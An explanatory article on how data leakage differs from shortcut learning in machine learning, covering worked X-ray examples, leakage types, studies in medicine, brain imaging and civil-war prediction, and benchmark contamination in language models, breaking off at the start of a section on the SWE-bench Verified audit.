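# How data leakage differs from spurious correlation in machine learning

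## What a test score is meant to show, and two ways it can mislead

Machine learning means building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers gather thousands of X-rays that radiologists have already read, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly agree with the radiologists' findings. The finished program is called a model. This kind of model is a classifier, because it sorts images into classes, here "ill" and "healthy". Before anyone relies on it, the engineers should estimate how often it will be right. They usually do this with a test score, which is the share of correct answers on examples they held back from the algorithm.

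Two faults can make that score misleading, and people often confuse them. One is data leakage, in which training or the model's inputs include information that would not be available when the model is really used. The other starts with a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes along with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. A model that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. Both faults can produce a high test score followed by worse performance in real use, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

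Both problems matter in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers across 17 scientific fields that leakage had affected. By mid-2024 their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Evaluations of current general-purpose AI also often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

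### Training sets, test sets and the people outside them

Each example in a dataset has features and a label. A feature is any property of the example that a model can use, such as a patient's age, the brightness of one pixel or a texture that spans many pixels. The label is the answer the model has to produce. The algorithm builds the model from one group of examples, the training set. Engineers hold back another group, the test set. They run the finished model on the test set, compare its answers with the labels, and report the result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

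Models need to be tested on new data because a model can do perfectly on its training set by storing the answers. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains this with two students preparing for an exam. The first has memorised the answers to every past paper. The second has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets about 90% of questions right. If the examiners reuse old questions, the first student scores 100% and beats the second. On new questions, the first student may freeze while the second might still get 90%, so the examiners need new questions to tell whether a student has learned more than the old answers.

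Test examples are drawn from a distribution, which describes how often each combination of features and label occurs. One hospital's X-rays, for example, include a certain share from elderly patients and a certain share from portable machines, with a certain rate of pneumonia in each group. Engineers commonly shuffle their data and set part of it aside at random for testing, so the training and test sets share a distribution, as most machine learning theory assumes.

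The model's users may care about a wider group of cases. The target population is the set of cases about which someone makes a claim of performance, such as future patients at any hospital in the country. It can differ greatly from the patients whose images were on the server. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers often test medical models on whatever dataset is convenient, and argue for estimating performance in the population and setting where doctors will use the model.

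### Two conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a test score as a measurement and ask what must be true for it to support a conclusion. A model's empirical error is its average error over the test items. People want to know its expected error, which is the average over an endless supply of cases from the same distribution. The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Applying the result to other data requires a further assumption, called external validity, that performance holds up when the distribution changes in ways that matter for the claim.

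Having enough test items is the easy part. With 1,000 of them, a classifier whose true accuracy is 70% will score between about 67% and 73% nineteen times in twenty, and a larger test set narrows that range. For telling leakage from shortcuts, the rest comes down to two conditions:

- No information about the test items shaped the model.
- The relations between features and labels in the test data also hold in the target population.

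Leakage violates the first condition. A shortcut makes the score misleading when the second fails, but as long as the spurious correlation holds among the people the model will serve, the score remains a good forecast. More test data of the same kind fixes neither problem, because it only makes the wrong number more precise.

### An invented example

In this invented example, two hospitals each supply 500 X-rays to a test set of 1,000, and each hospital's machine prints its own mark in the corner of the image. 90% of the patients at the first hospital are ill, compared with 10% at the second.

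Classifier A bases its answers on the lungs and correctly classifies 70% of X-rays it has not seen, for ill and healthy patients alike. Through a clerical mistake, 200 of the 1,000 test X-rays were also in its training set, and it has memorised their labels. It gets all 200 of those right, plus 560 (70%) of the other 800, so its test score is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%.

Classifier B had no test images in its training set. It ignores the lungs and uses only the mark, labeling every image from the first hospital "ill" and every image from the second "healthy". It is right about 450 patients at each hospital, so it scores 90%.

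The engineers then collect two more sets of X-rays. The first is a fresh same-source test, with patients from the same two hospitals who had no images in the training data. The second is a shifted test, in which the relationship between the suspected feature and the label has changed. Here, half the patients with each corner mark are ill.

| Test (invented figures) | Classifier A: leakage | Classifier B: shortcut |
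|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 76% | 90% |
| Fresh same-source test | 70% | 90% |
| Shifted test | 70% | 50% |

A loses its six unearned points when it is tested on new patients, but loses no more after that, because its remaining skill depends on the lungs. B's score doesn't drop on new patients from the same source. It wouldn't drop even with ten thousand of them, since they would have the same marks and the same rates of illness. When the mark no longer predicts illness, B does no better than chance. If the two hospitals swapped their rates of illness, B would be right for one patient in ten.

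The two scores also mislead in different ways. A's 76% is not its accuracy on any group of new patients in the example. B's 90% is correct for patients at those two hospitals, and misleads only when someone offers it as evidence about patients elsewhere or about B's ability to recognise a diseased lung. This makes it hard to choose between the models, because B beats A on the original test and by a wider margin on the more careful fresh test.

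Leakage raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, so it can hide the difference between them. If a share *s* of the test items leaked, and the model reproduces all of their labels, then a model with true accuracy *a* scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. This exceeds its true accuracy by *s*(1 − *a*). For Classifier A, the excess is 0.2 × 0.3, or six percentage points. With the same leak, a model with 99% true accuracy would gain only 0.2 points.

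Leakage and reliance on shortcuts both differ from ordinary overfitting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that an overfitted model fits accidents of its training set and then does badly on new cases, even those from the same population. A clean test set exposes overfitting through a high training score and a low test score. Leakage hides this gap, and a shortcut doesn't produce one when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes overfitting features, which already fail on new data from the same distribution, from shortcut features, which fail only on data that differ from it.

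### Why real cases are less clean

Classifier B has a well-known real counterpart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking patients in the pooled data by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from a third, in Indiana. The researchers had kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split, so memorising patients cannot explain the score of 0.931.

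They then ran an experiment to see whether the unequal rates were responsible. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and changed only how the cases were spread between the two. When both had the same rate, the network did about equally well on its own institutions and on Indiana. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network improved on new patients from the two institutions, and the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. That is the mechanism of Classifier B, though in a diluted form. An AUC of 0.815 is far above guessing, and the natural reading is that the network had learned something about lungs as well as something about hospitals. (How much is hard to pin down: Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

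A drop at a new site does not prove a shortcut, either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The paper takes this as a sign that the models relied on quirks of the source, on the reasoning that a model using genuine signs of disease should generalise well. But *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, points out that a change of population degrades almost any model, including one that learned the right features. Patients and measuring procedures differ between places and change over time, which is why *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats uneven performance as normal. The inference from the COVID-19 drop therefore depends on the assumption that real signs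 of disease look much the same at every hospital. Classifier A's steady 70% on the shifted test was a simplification in the invented example.

Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of loss separately for household rubbish in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*. They took 4,160 photographs of 172 objects in northern Bangladesh, with many views of each object. When they split the photographs at random, 155 of the objects appeared in both the training set and the test set. A small image network trained only on these photographs scored 98.2% on that split (on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms) and 79.5% on objects absent from its training set. The same network design, first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, scored 100% and 97.9%. The leak raised the weak model's score by nearly 19 points and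 the strong model's by about 2, much as we would expect from the algebra above.

Jahan and colleagues then tested the models on photographs from Dhaka, where the pretrained models' accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower than on unseen objects from the original collection. Leakage did not cause this drop, and a shortcut may not have either, since the researchers had checked two of the models for reliance on image quality and found little sign of it. No model recognised any mango peels from Dhaka, possibly because the peels look different there, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

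A dataset can also contain both leakage and shortcuts, and finding the leakage may give false reassurance about the shortcuts. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Under a careless random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Nearly all the real articles also contained the name of the news agency Reuters. Removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was largely house style, because all the real articles came from Reuters and the fake ones from other publishers. On LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements, Verma's models ranked true and false claims at close to chance, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Some of that drop must come from the change of material, since LIAR statements average 18 words and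 the news articles 415. In a milder test, on new topics within the original collection, the best simple model lost about five points of average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones.

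## Data leakage: its definition and the ways it happens

The duplicated news articles in Verma's collection are the most obvious kind of leakage, because the same text appears in both the training set and the test set. Most leaks are harder to see. For example, an average computed at the wrong stage, such as before the data is split, can add information about the answer to the data even though every row looks normal.

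### What a model may legitimately know

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target, or label, is what the model has to predict.

The word "legitimately" is essential to the definition, because every useful feature carries some information about the target. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. A new patient without a diagnosis has no such prescription, so the model lacks its most informative input when a doctor needs the prediction. If the patient does take the drugs, there is nothing left to predict. The same feature could be legitimate in a model that predicts strokes. Legitimacy depends on the target and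 on when the model is used, and nobody can judge it from the data without knowing the field.

The most familiar requirement is that a model must not use information from after the moment of prediction, which people who build clinical models call the "no time machine" rule. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* describes an investment system that forecast the next day's direction of a market index with 70% accuracy. A consultant eventually reproduced its output with a simple average of yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's prices.

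People also break the rule by doing things in the wrong order. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' results from the logs of online courses, puts the requirement formally. Let *R* be all the records about one student, and let τ(*r*) be the time of record *r*. The records available at a cutoff time *t* are

*R*(≤*t*) = { *r* in *R* : τ(*r*) ≤ *t* }.

The student's features at time *t* are free of leakage if they are a fixed function of *R*(≤*t*) only. The paper adds that the data must be cut off at *t* before any averaging or joining of tables. Suppose two students each log in ten times a week for four weeks, then one drops out and the other continues at the same rate to the end of a twelve-week course. If an analyst averages each student's logins over the whole course before restricting the table to week four, the student who stayed has an average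 of 10 and the one who dropped out has an average of 3.3, even though their records were identical through week four.

Following the rule is not always enough. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2024) argues that clinical models need a subtler test that considers when a model makes its predictions, from whose perspective, and for which patients. For instance, doctors order blood cultures before diagnosing sepsis, but the order shows that they already suspect an infection. A model that relies on such orders may score well without giving the staff any new information.

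To prevent leaks, Kaufman and colleagues propose that whoever collects the data record with each value what is needed to judge its legitimacy, such as when it became known. In the next stage, which they call learn-predict separation, the modeller builds the training data only from information that is legitimate for the cases on which the model will be judged. "Learning" here includes running the training algorithm and also steps such as filling in missing values and choosing features, where researchers most often make mistakes without noticing.

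### Eight types of leak

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the leaks in their survey into eight types, in three groups.

| Group | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not cleanly separate | No test set | Researchers score the model on the data that trained it |
| | Preprocessing on all the data | They fill gaps or rebalance the classes before the split |
| | Feature selection on all the data | They use the test labels when choosing the inputs |
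| | Duplicates | The same record lands on both sides |
| The model uses illegitimate features | (not subdivided) | An input stands in for the answer, as with the blood-pressure drugs |
| The test set does not represent the target population | Temporal leakage | Some training data are later than the test data |
| | Dependence between training and test cases | The same patient appears on both sides |
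| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out some of the cases that the claim covers, such as borderline autism |

Some researchers would shorten the list. For example, *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) classifies sampling bias as a fault of evaluation rather than a leak. Nearly everyone accepts the mechanisms below as leakage.

### Copies, patients and plastic bottles

A random split assigns each row to training or testing without regard to the other rows. If a record appears twice and 80% of the rows go to training, a copy in the test set has an 80% chance of having its duplicate in the training set. A flexible model can memorize the duplicate's label and predict it for the test copy.

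Rebalancing a dataset before splitting it can put copies of the same row in both the training and test sets. When a disease is rare, engineers often oversample, copying the rows of ill patients until the classes are closer in size. Suppose they end up with ten copies of each ill patient's row and then split the data 80 to 20. A copy in the test set is new to the model only if the other nine are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Practically every ill patient in the test set therefore also appears in the training set. Engineers can avoid this by splitting first and copying rows only within the training set.

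Leakage can occur even when the training and test rows are not identical. Two tissue slides from one patient are different images, but they share a label, so a model that recognises the patient can reuse the label it saw in training. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from such slides and had the same patients in both its training and test sets, so it did not test its claim about new patients. Proteins from the same family cause a similar problem in work on protein function.

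This kind of leakage can be common across a whole field. Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier studies of waste images. Twenty had split their data image by image, nine did not describe the split, and one added test photographs from a different day. None reported splitting by object. Most of the datasets had no record of which photographs showed the same item, so splitting them by object was impossible.

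To fix this for their own data, the researchers grouped the photographs by visual similarity, checked the groups by hand, and divided the data into five parts, keeping all photographs of an object in the same part. They tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. A small network they designed and trained from scratch scored 96.9% on the random split and 81.4% on unseen objects. The random split was also no help in choosing between three pretrained networks, because all three scored exactly 100% on it.

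This matters for a sorting plant because, on unseen objects, the networks trained from scratch missed 11% to 13% of the medical items, such as syringes, while the pretrained ones missed under 1%. The study had only five to ten objects in each class, so its figures are rough (the 95% interval for the best model runs from 94.5% to 99.4%), but a gap of 15 to 19 points is much larger than that uncertainty.

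The random-split scores measure how well a machine would perform if it handled the same bottles again, and a few machines do work under such conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this by counting an overlap of people or objects between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same overlap.

### Preprocessing before the split

Raw data nearly always need some preparation before training. UCSB Library's *Data leakage* describes two routine steps, replacing missing values with the average and dividing each column by its average or maximum. Computing these averages and maximums from the full dataset lets the test rows influence the values in the training rows.

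The harm depends on what goes into the computation. Including 2,000 test patients in the average age of 10,000 patients hardly changes the average. Filling gaps with a method that uses the label can do more harm. Suppose each row of a table is a country in one year, and the label is whether it had a civil war that year. Some rows lack a figure for national income per person, so an analyst fills each gap with the average for rows with the same label, which is $1,100 for the war years and $4,800 for the peaceful ones. Each filled-in number now reveals the label, in the test set as well as in the training set. A model can predict war in these rows just by learning to look for an income of exactly $1,100.

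### A very good model made of noise

Choosing features on all the data is a leak that can make a model look almost perfect when there is nothing to learn. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, simulates this with 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 predictors, which are random numbers unrelated to the classes. An analyst keeps the 100 predictors that correlate best with the labels across all 50 cases, and then estimates the error by cross-validation. To do this, the analyst divides the cases into parts and tests the model on each part in turn, after training it on the others.

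The textbook's estimated error is about 3%, but the true error is 50%, since no model can beat a coin toss on random numbers. *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap*, a set of lecture slides with the same example, puts the estimate at zero. The small difference may be because the textbook uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training case, while the slides suggest logistic regression, which adds up evidence from all 100 predictors.

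A little arithmetic shows why either figure is plausible:

- Across 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14.
- The best 100 of 5,000 are the top 2%. Their correlations, ignoring the sign, start at about 0.33 and average about 0.37.
- With two classes of equal size, a correlation of 0.37 means that the class averages lie about 0.8 standard deviations apart. One such predictor is a weak guide.
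- The 100 predictors are independent of one another. Added together with the right signs, they put the classes about √100 × 0.8 = 8 standard deviations apart, and then hardly any case falls on the wrong side.

In the next 50 cases, all these gaps would vanish, because they were accidents of the first 50.

Cross-validation fails to reveal the problem because the analyst chose the predictors before it began. Suppose the 50 cases are split into ten parts of five. When the first part is left out, the classifier trains on the other 45 cases. But the analyst had already used the labels of all 50 to pick the predictors, so the predictors also line up with the labels of the five left out. The same is true of every other part, since the same 100 predictors are used throughout. As *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* puts it, the resampling "is not being exposed to the variation in the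 selection process". If the analyst selects predictors afresh each time, using only the 45 training labels, the chosen predictors have no relation to the labels of the five cases left out, and the estimate returns to about 50%.

The slides also apply the idea to real data from a well-known study of breast cancer. Its researchers measured 4,918 genes in 78 patients and built a predictor of prognosis from the 70 genes that correlated best with the outcome. In a logistic regression with six clinical measurements, this gene predictor has a coefficient of 4.1, far larger than any of the others. But that coefficient is inflated, because the researchers chose the genes using the same patients' outcomes. A fairer calculation, in which each patient's prediction comes from genes chosen without that patient's data, gives a coefficient of 1.5, about the same as the 1.6 for a single clinical sign, the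 growth of the tumour into blood vessels. The genes still predicted something, but they no longer had a lead over what doctors could already measure.

### Training on the future

A random split can also leak information from the future. Suppose a civil war lasts from 1991 to 1995, and the split puts 1993 in the test set and the other years in the training set. Even if every feature in the 1993 row was known in 1993, as the "no time machine" rule requires, the model can use the training rows for 1992 and 1994 to infer that the country was at war in 1993. A forecaster in 1993 would not have had the 1994 data. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore require that, when a model predicts future outcomes, no test data come from before the training data.

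The same thing happens on shorter timescales. Apicella and colleagues describe work on wearable sensors in which engineers cut a continuous recording into overlapping frames, so a random split puts parts of the same signal in both the training and test sets. They also cite research on automating the operation of computer systems, where random splits gave misleadingly higher scores than splits by date.

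Filtering data by date does not remove the hindsight of the people who build the model. An analyst who tests a forecasting method on data from 2008 knows that banks failed that year and may choose features with that in mind. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) calls this kind of hindsight a grey area, which is reasonable because analysts should use what they know about their subject.

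### How common it is

The survey of 17 fields rests on 22 earlier papers, each of which looked for errors in its own field. It counted 294 affected papers, though later articles sometimes give the total as 329. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same mistakes, which makes the papers hard to find, and most of the reviewers had read only the text of the studies, not the code. Their running list has since grown, which is consistent with a lower bound, but the growth does not show whether leakage is becoming more frequent, because people have kept looking for it.

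Rates of leakage are harder to find than totals. Apicella and colleagues report that one review found suspected leakage in more than half of 32 papers on detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain images. Another team automatically scanned about 100,000 public code files and found signs of leakage in roughly 30%. The team notes that the scan looked for patterns in the code without accounting for each program's purpose, so some of those hits were probably harmless. Even a confirmed leak may not have changed a paper's conclusion, and checking requires correcting the analysis and running it again.

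### Civil wars and logistic regression

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study civil wars, mainly to explain past ones. Several newer papers reported far better predictions from more complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

A systematic search found 124 papers. Twelve of these predicted civil war, used separate training and test sets, and had published their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked all twelve and found leakage in four, the same four that claimed complex methods performed clearly better. All four had appeared in leading journals. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The last used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

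With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC, the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The old logistic regression models performed this well even though their designers were not trying to maximise predictive accuracy.

The leaks affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones gained more. The earlier formula gave the larger gain to weaker models because it assumed that every model reproduces all the leaked labels. Real models differ in how much leaked information they can absorb, and a random forest can exploit a faint, irregular trace that a logistic regression misses. A leak can therefore make the more flexible method look better than it is, which gives a researcher comparing methods an attractive result to publish.

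This literature had weaknesses besides leakage. Nine of the twelve papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One paper without leakage reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% interval for that AUC at 0.66 to 0.95.

### Leaks that matter and leaks that don't

Four papers from one field cannot show which leaks do the most damage. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) instead started with a clean analysis and deliberately added leaks, in more than 400 variants. They used brain scans from four large collections of children and young people. For each person, they calculated how closely activity in every pair of 268 brain regions was related, which gave 35,778 connections. A linear model then used only the most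 promising 5% of these connections to predict the person's age, score on a reasoning test, and degree of attention problems.

The table shows results for one collection of about 400 to 600 people. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and true values without any leak, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
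| No leak | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Choosing connections on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicating 20% of the participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing background variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The right-hand column shows the same effect as the textbook simulation, but in real brain scans. The scans contained no usable information about attention problems, yet choosing the connections on all the data produced a respectable correlation of 0.48. The result for age, which the scans predict well, barely changed. This leak had the least effect on the collection with nearly 8,000 participants, as expected, because chance correlations shrink as the number of cases grows.

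Rosenblatt and colleagues describe leakage in a prominent 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people from brain scans. Other researchers removed the leak in its feature selection and found no predictive power left. The journal later retracted the article, which had been cited 254 times by then.

The lower half of the table is more reassuring. Having relatives split between the training and test data made almost no difference, mainly because 471 of the 605 participants had no family members in the dataset. In another dataset, restricted to pairs of twins, the effect was still small, at 0.02 to 0.04. One leak made the scores worse, so a leaky result can't be assumed to be too high. These averages come from large samples, though. With only 100 participants, the effect of splitting relatives ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 in one of the tests, depending on who was in the sample.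 The models were also simple and linear, and neural networks may well be more vulnerable because they can memorise more.

Leakage can also change a model without changing its score. Having relatives in both the training and test sets altered the weights that the model gave to different brain connections, even where accuracy stayed the same. This matters to neuroscientists who want to know which parts of the brain are involved.

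In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited a program for detecting autism with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people with the condition and the accuracy for people without it, so guessing gives 0.5. They found five leaks and closed them in stages.

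Most of the score came from two ten-item questionnaires that the program used alongside brain scans. The "diagnosis" in the data was only whether the items added up to a certain total, four on the toddlers' form and seven on the adults', so the model had just learned to add up the answers. Without the questionnaires, the score fell to 0.637. The program had also kept whichever version of the model did best on the test site, and had generated some of its supposed predictions from the labels. Correcting both brought the score down to 0.557. It then rose to 0.646 when the researchers fixed the way the program combined its predictions and switched to a better model in the same step, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of the leak.

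The last leak came from the correction for differences between scanners, which the program had calculated using scans that included the test site's. Closing it lowered the score by only 0.013, in line with the small effect in the earlier brain-scan experiments. That drop doesn't affect whether a doctor should use the program, since a score of 0.632 is useless for diagnosis. But the leak can matter when comparing model designs. In a separate comparison, it raised the AUC of two of the models by two to three points, which is more than the advantage papers in this field usually report for one design over another.

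## Test contamination in language models

Ubaida and colleagues could trace the five leaks in the autism program because they had its code and data. Outsiders rarely have either for a large language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers train the model on trillions of these pieces, called tokens, mostly collected from the web. They then score it on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with known answers. Test contamination means that a benchmark's questions, their answers or close equivalents were in the training text.

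### Why nobody can vouch for the split

In the X-ray example, one team held all the images and set some aside before training. Nobody does this for language models. Researchers write a benchmark and publish it with the answers so that others can check their results. People copy it into code repositories, forum posts and papers. Later, a company collects a large part of the web and trains a model on it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most public test sets, if not all, eventually end up in the standard collections of web text, which grow every few months.

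Benchmark questions often come from the web. Medical benchmarks reuse old exam questions, and coding benchmarks reuse fixes programmers made to public software. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training text would still leave those originals.

Contamination can also enter at several stages of training. A model is first pre-trained on web text and then post-trained. Two common forms of post-training are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Each stage has its own data, which companies seldom publish. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked the ten leading models on one public leaderboard and found that none had disclosed its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large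 Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) calls it "all but certain" that such data include test items from widely used benchmarks.

### Exact copies, partial copies and the same problem in other words

An exact copy contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A partial copy shares only some of the item's text. For instance, it may omit the answer or change a few words. In soft contamination, a training item poses the same problem as the test item in different words, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

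*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The task in item 297 is to write a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", such as turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The official solution keeps a pile of lists still to be unpacked, works through it from the end, and reverses the result. One language model's training data contained a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have almost no lines in common, but a model that has learned the second can solve item 297.

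Whoever wrote that function had probably never heard of MBPP, since programmers flatten lists all the time, so keeping MBPP secret would not have helped. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) builds on this point by classifying contamination according to which remedy fails against it. A private test set keeps its items out of the training data, in any wording. It does not help if the model was trained on the case report behind a question, or on news of an event it is asked to predict. It also does not help when the training data contain so many problems built on the same template that a new one is easy, and the paper places soft contamination in this category.

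### How researchers look for it

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search for runs of text that appear in both the training data and the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method requires access to the training data, and it misses reworded items. It also raises false alarms. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so training data that includes Wikipedia shares long runs of text with SQuAD even if it contains none of the questions.

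Embeddings can help find reworded test items in training data. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compute embeddings for the test items and the training data, select the closest pairs, and use another language model to check whether each pair poses the same problem. This check is necessary because similar texts often pose different problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, were real duplicates. Compared with hand-assigned labels, their checking model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30% of one kind of duplicate in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The method also requires access to the training data and a lot of computing.

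#### Working from the model's probabilities

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a text without access to the training data. It assumes that a model gives higher probability to texts it was trained on. The investigator picks a threshold and classifies a text as part of the training data if its probability is above that threshold. However, predictable sentences get a high probability whether or not the model was trained on them. Shi and colleagues therefore look only at the least probable words in a text, reasoning that a text the model wasn't trained on contains more improbable words.

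Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and tested three common assumptions on text from models' pre-training. The detectors did about as well as guessing. Some earlier successes may have come from comparing older "seen" texts with newer "unseen" ones, which let the detector use dates as a shortcut. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that detectors based on memorisation fall towards chance after later training.

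Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control the rate of false alarms. A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and usually the order means nothing. A model that has never seen the file should find the published order no more probable, on average, than a shuffled one. The researchers cut the file into blocks and calculate for each block *S*

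*s* = log *P*(*S* in the published order) − average of log *P*(*S* shuffled).

Without contamination, *s* averages zero across the blocks. If the average is clearly positive, the model has probably seen the file. The test needs the model's probabilities but not its training data.

To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on text that included ten test sets. For every set that appeared ten times or more, the result had a probability of less than one in ten billion of arising by chance. The method missed the three sets that appeared once and became reliable at about four copies. It detects only verbatim copies of a file, and it gives wrong results if the order of the examples carries meaning. In MMLU, a collection of 57 subject tests, it flagged 14 of the files for models that could not have seen them.

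Oren and colleagues found little sign of widespread contamination in four well-known open models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma. That result depends on the assumption that those benchmarks list their items in no meaningful order.

#### Asking the model to recite

Anyone who can prompt a model can check for contamination by giving it the first half of a test question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. Failure is weak evidence that the question was not in the training data, because models usually reproduce only texts that appeared there many times. Success is also ambiguous, because a strong model may work out the second half from the first.

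*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for contamination by looking for test items that were not in the prompt. The study gave base models, which have had no post-training, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order, with their answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". Over many runs it produced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, with the official solutions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

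When the scores of four models on 20 benchmarks were recalculated with every recited item counted as wrong, ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The lower score underestimates ERNIE's ability, since it could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them. On HumanEval, its score dropped from 100% to 4%, but this doesn't measure how well it programs. The method also can't detect learning from reworded items, so a model that recites little may still have learned a lot from them.

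Benchmark makers can also prepare a test for contamination before they publish it. *DyePack* adds marked items with randomly chosen target answers. A model that hasn't trained on the test would match those answers only by chance, at a rate the makers can calculate exactly, so a model that matches more than chance would explain has trained on the test. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it works only if the makers add the marked items before publishing the benchmark.

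### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. For a year and a half, companies used the score as a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that they stop using it.

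For the audit, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others about each task for up to 15 turns, changing tactics as it went. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. In OpenAI's published examples:

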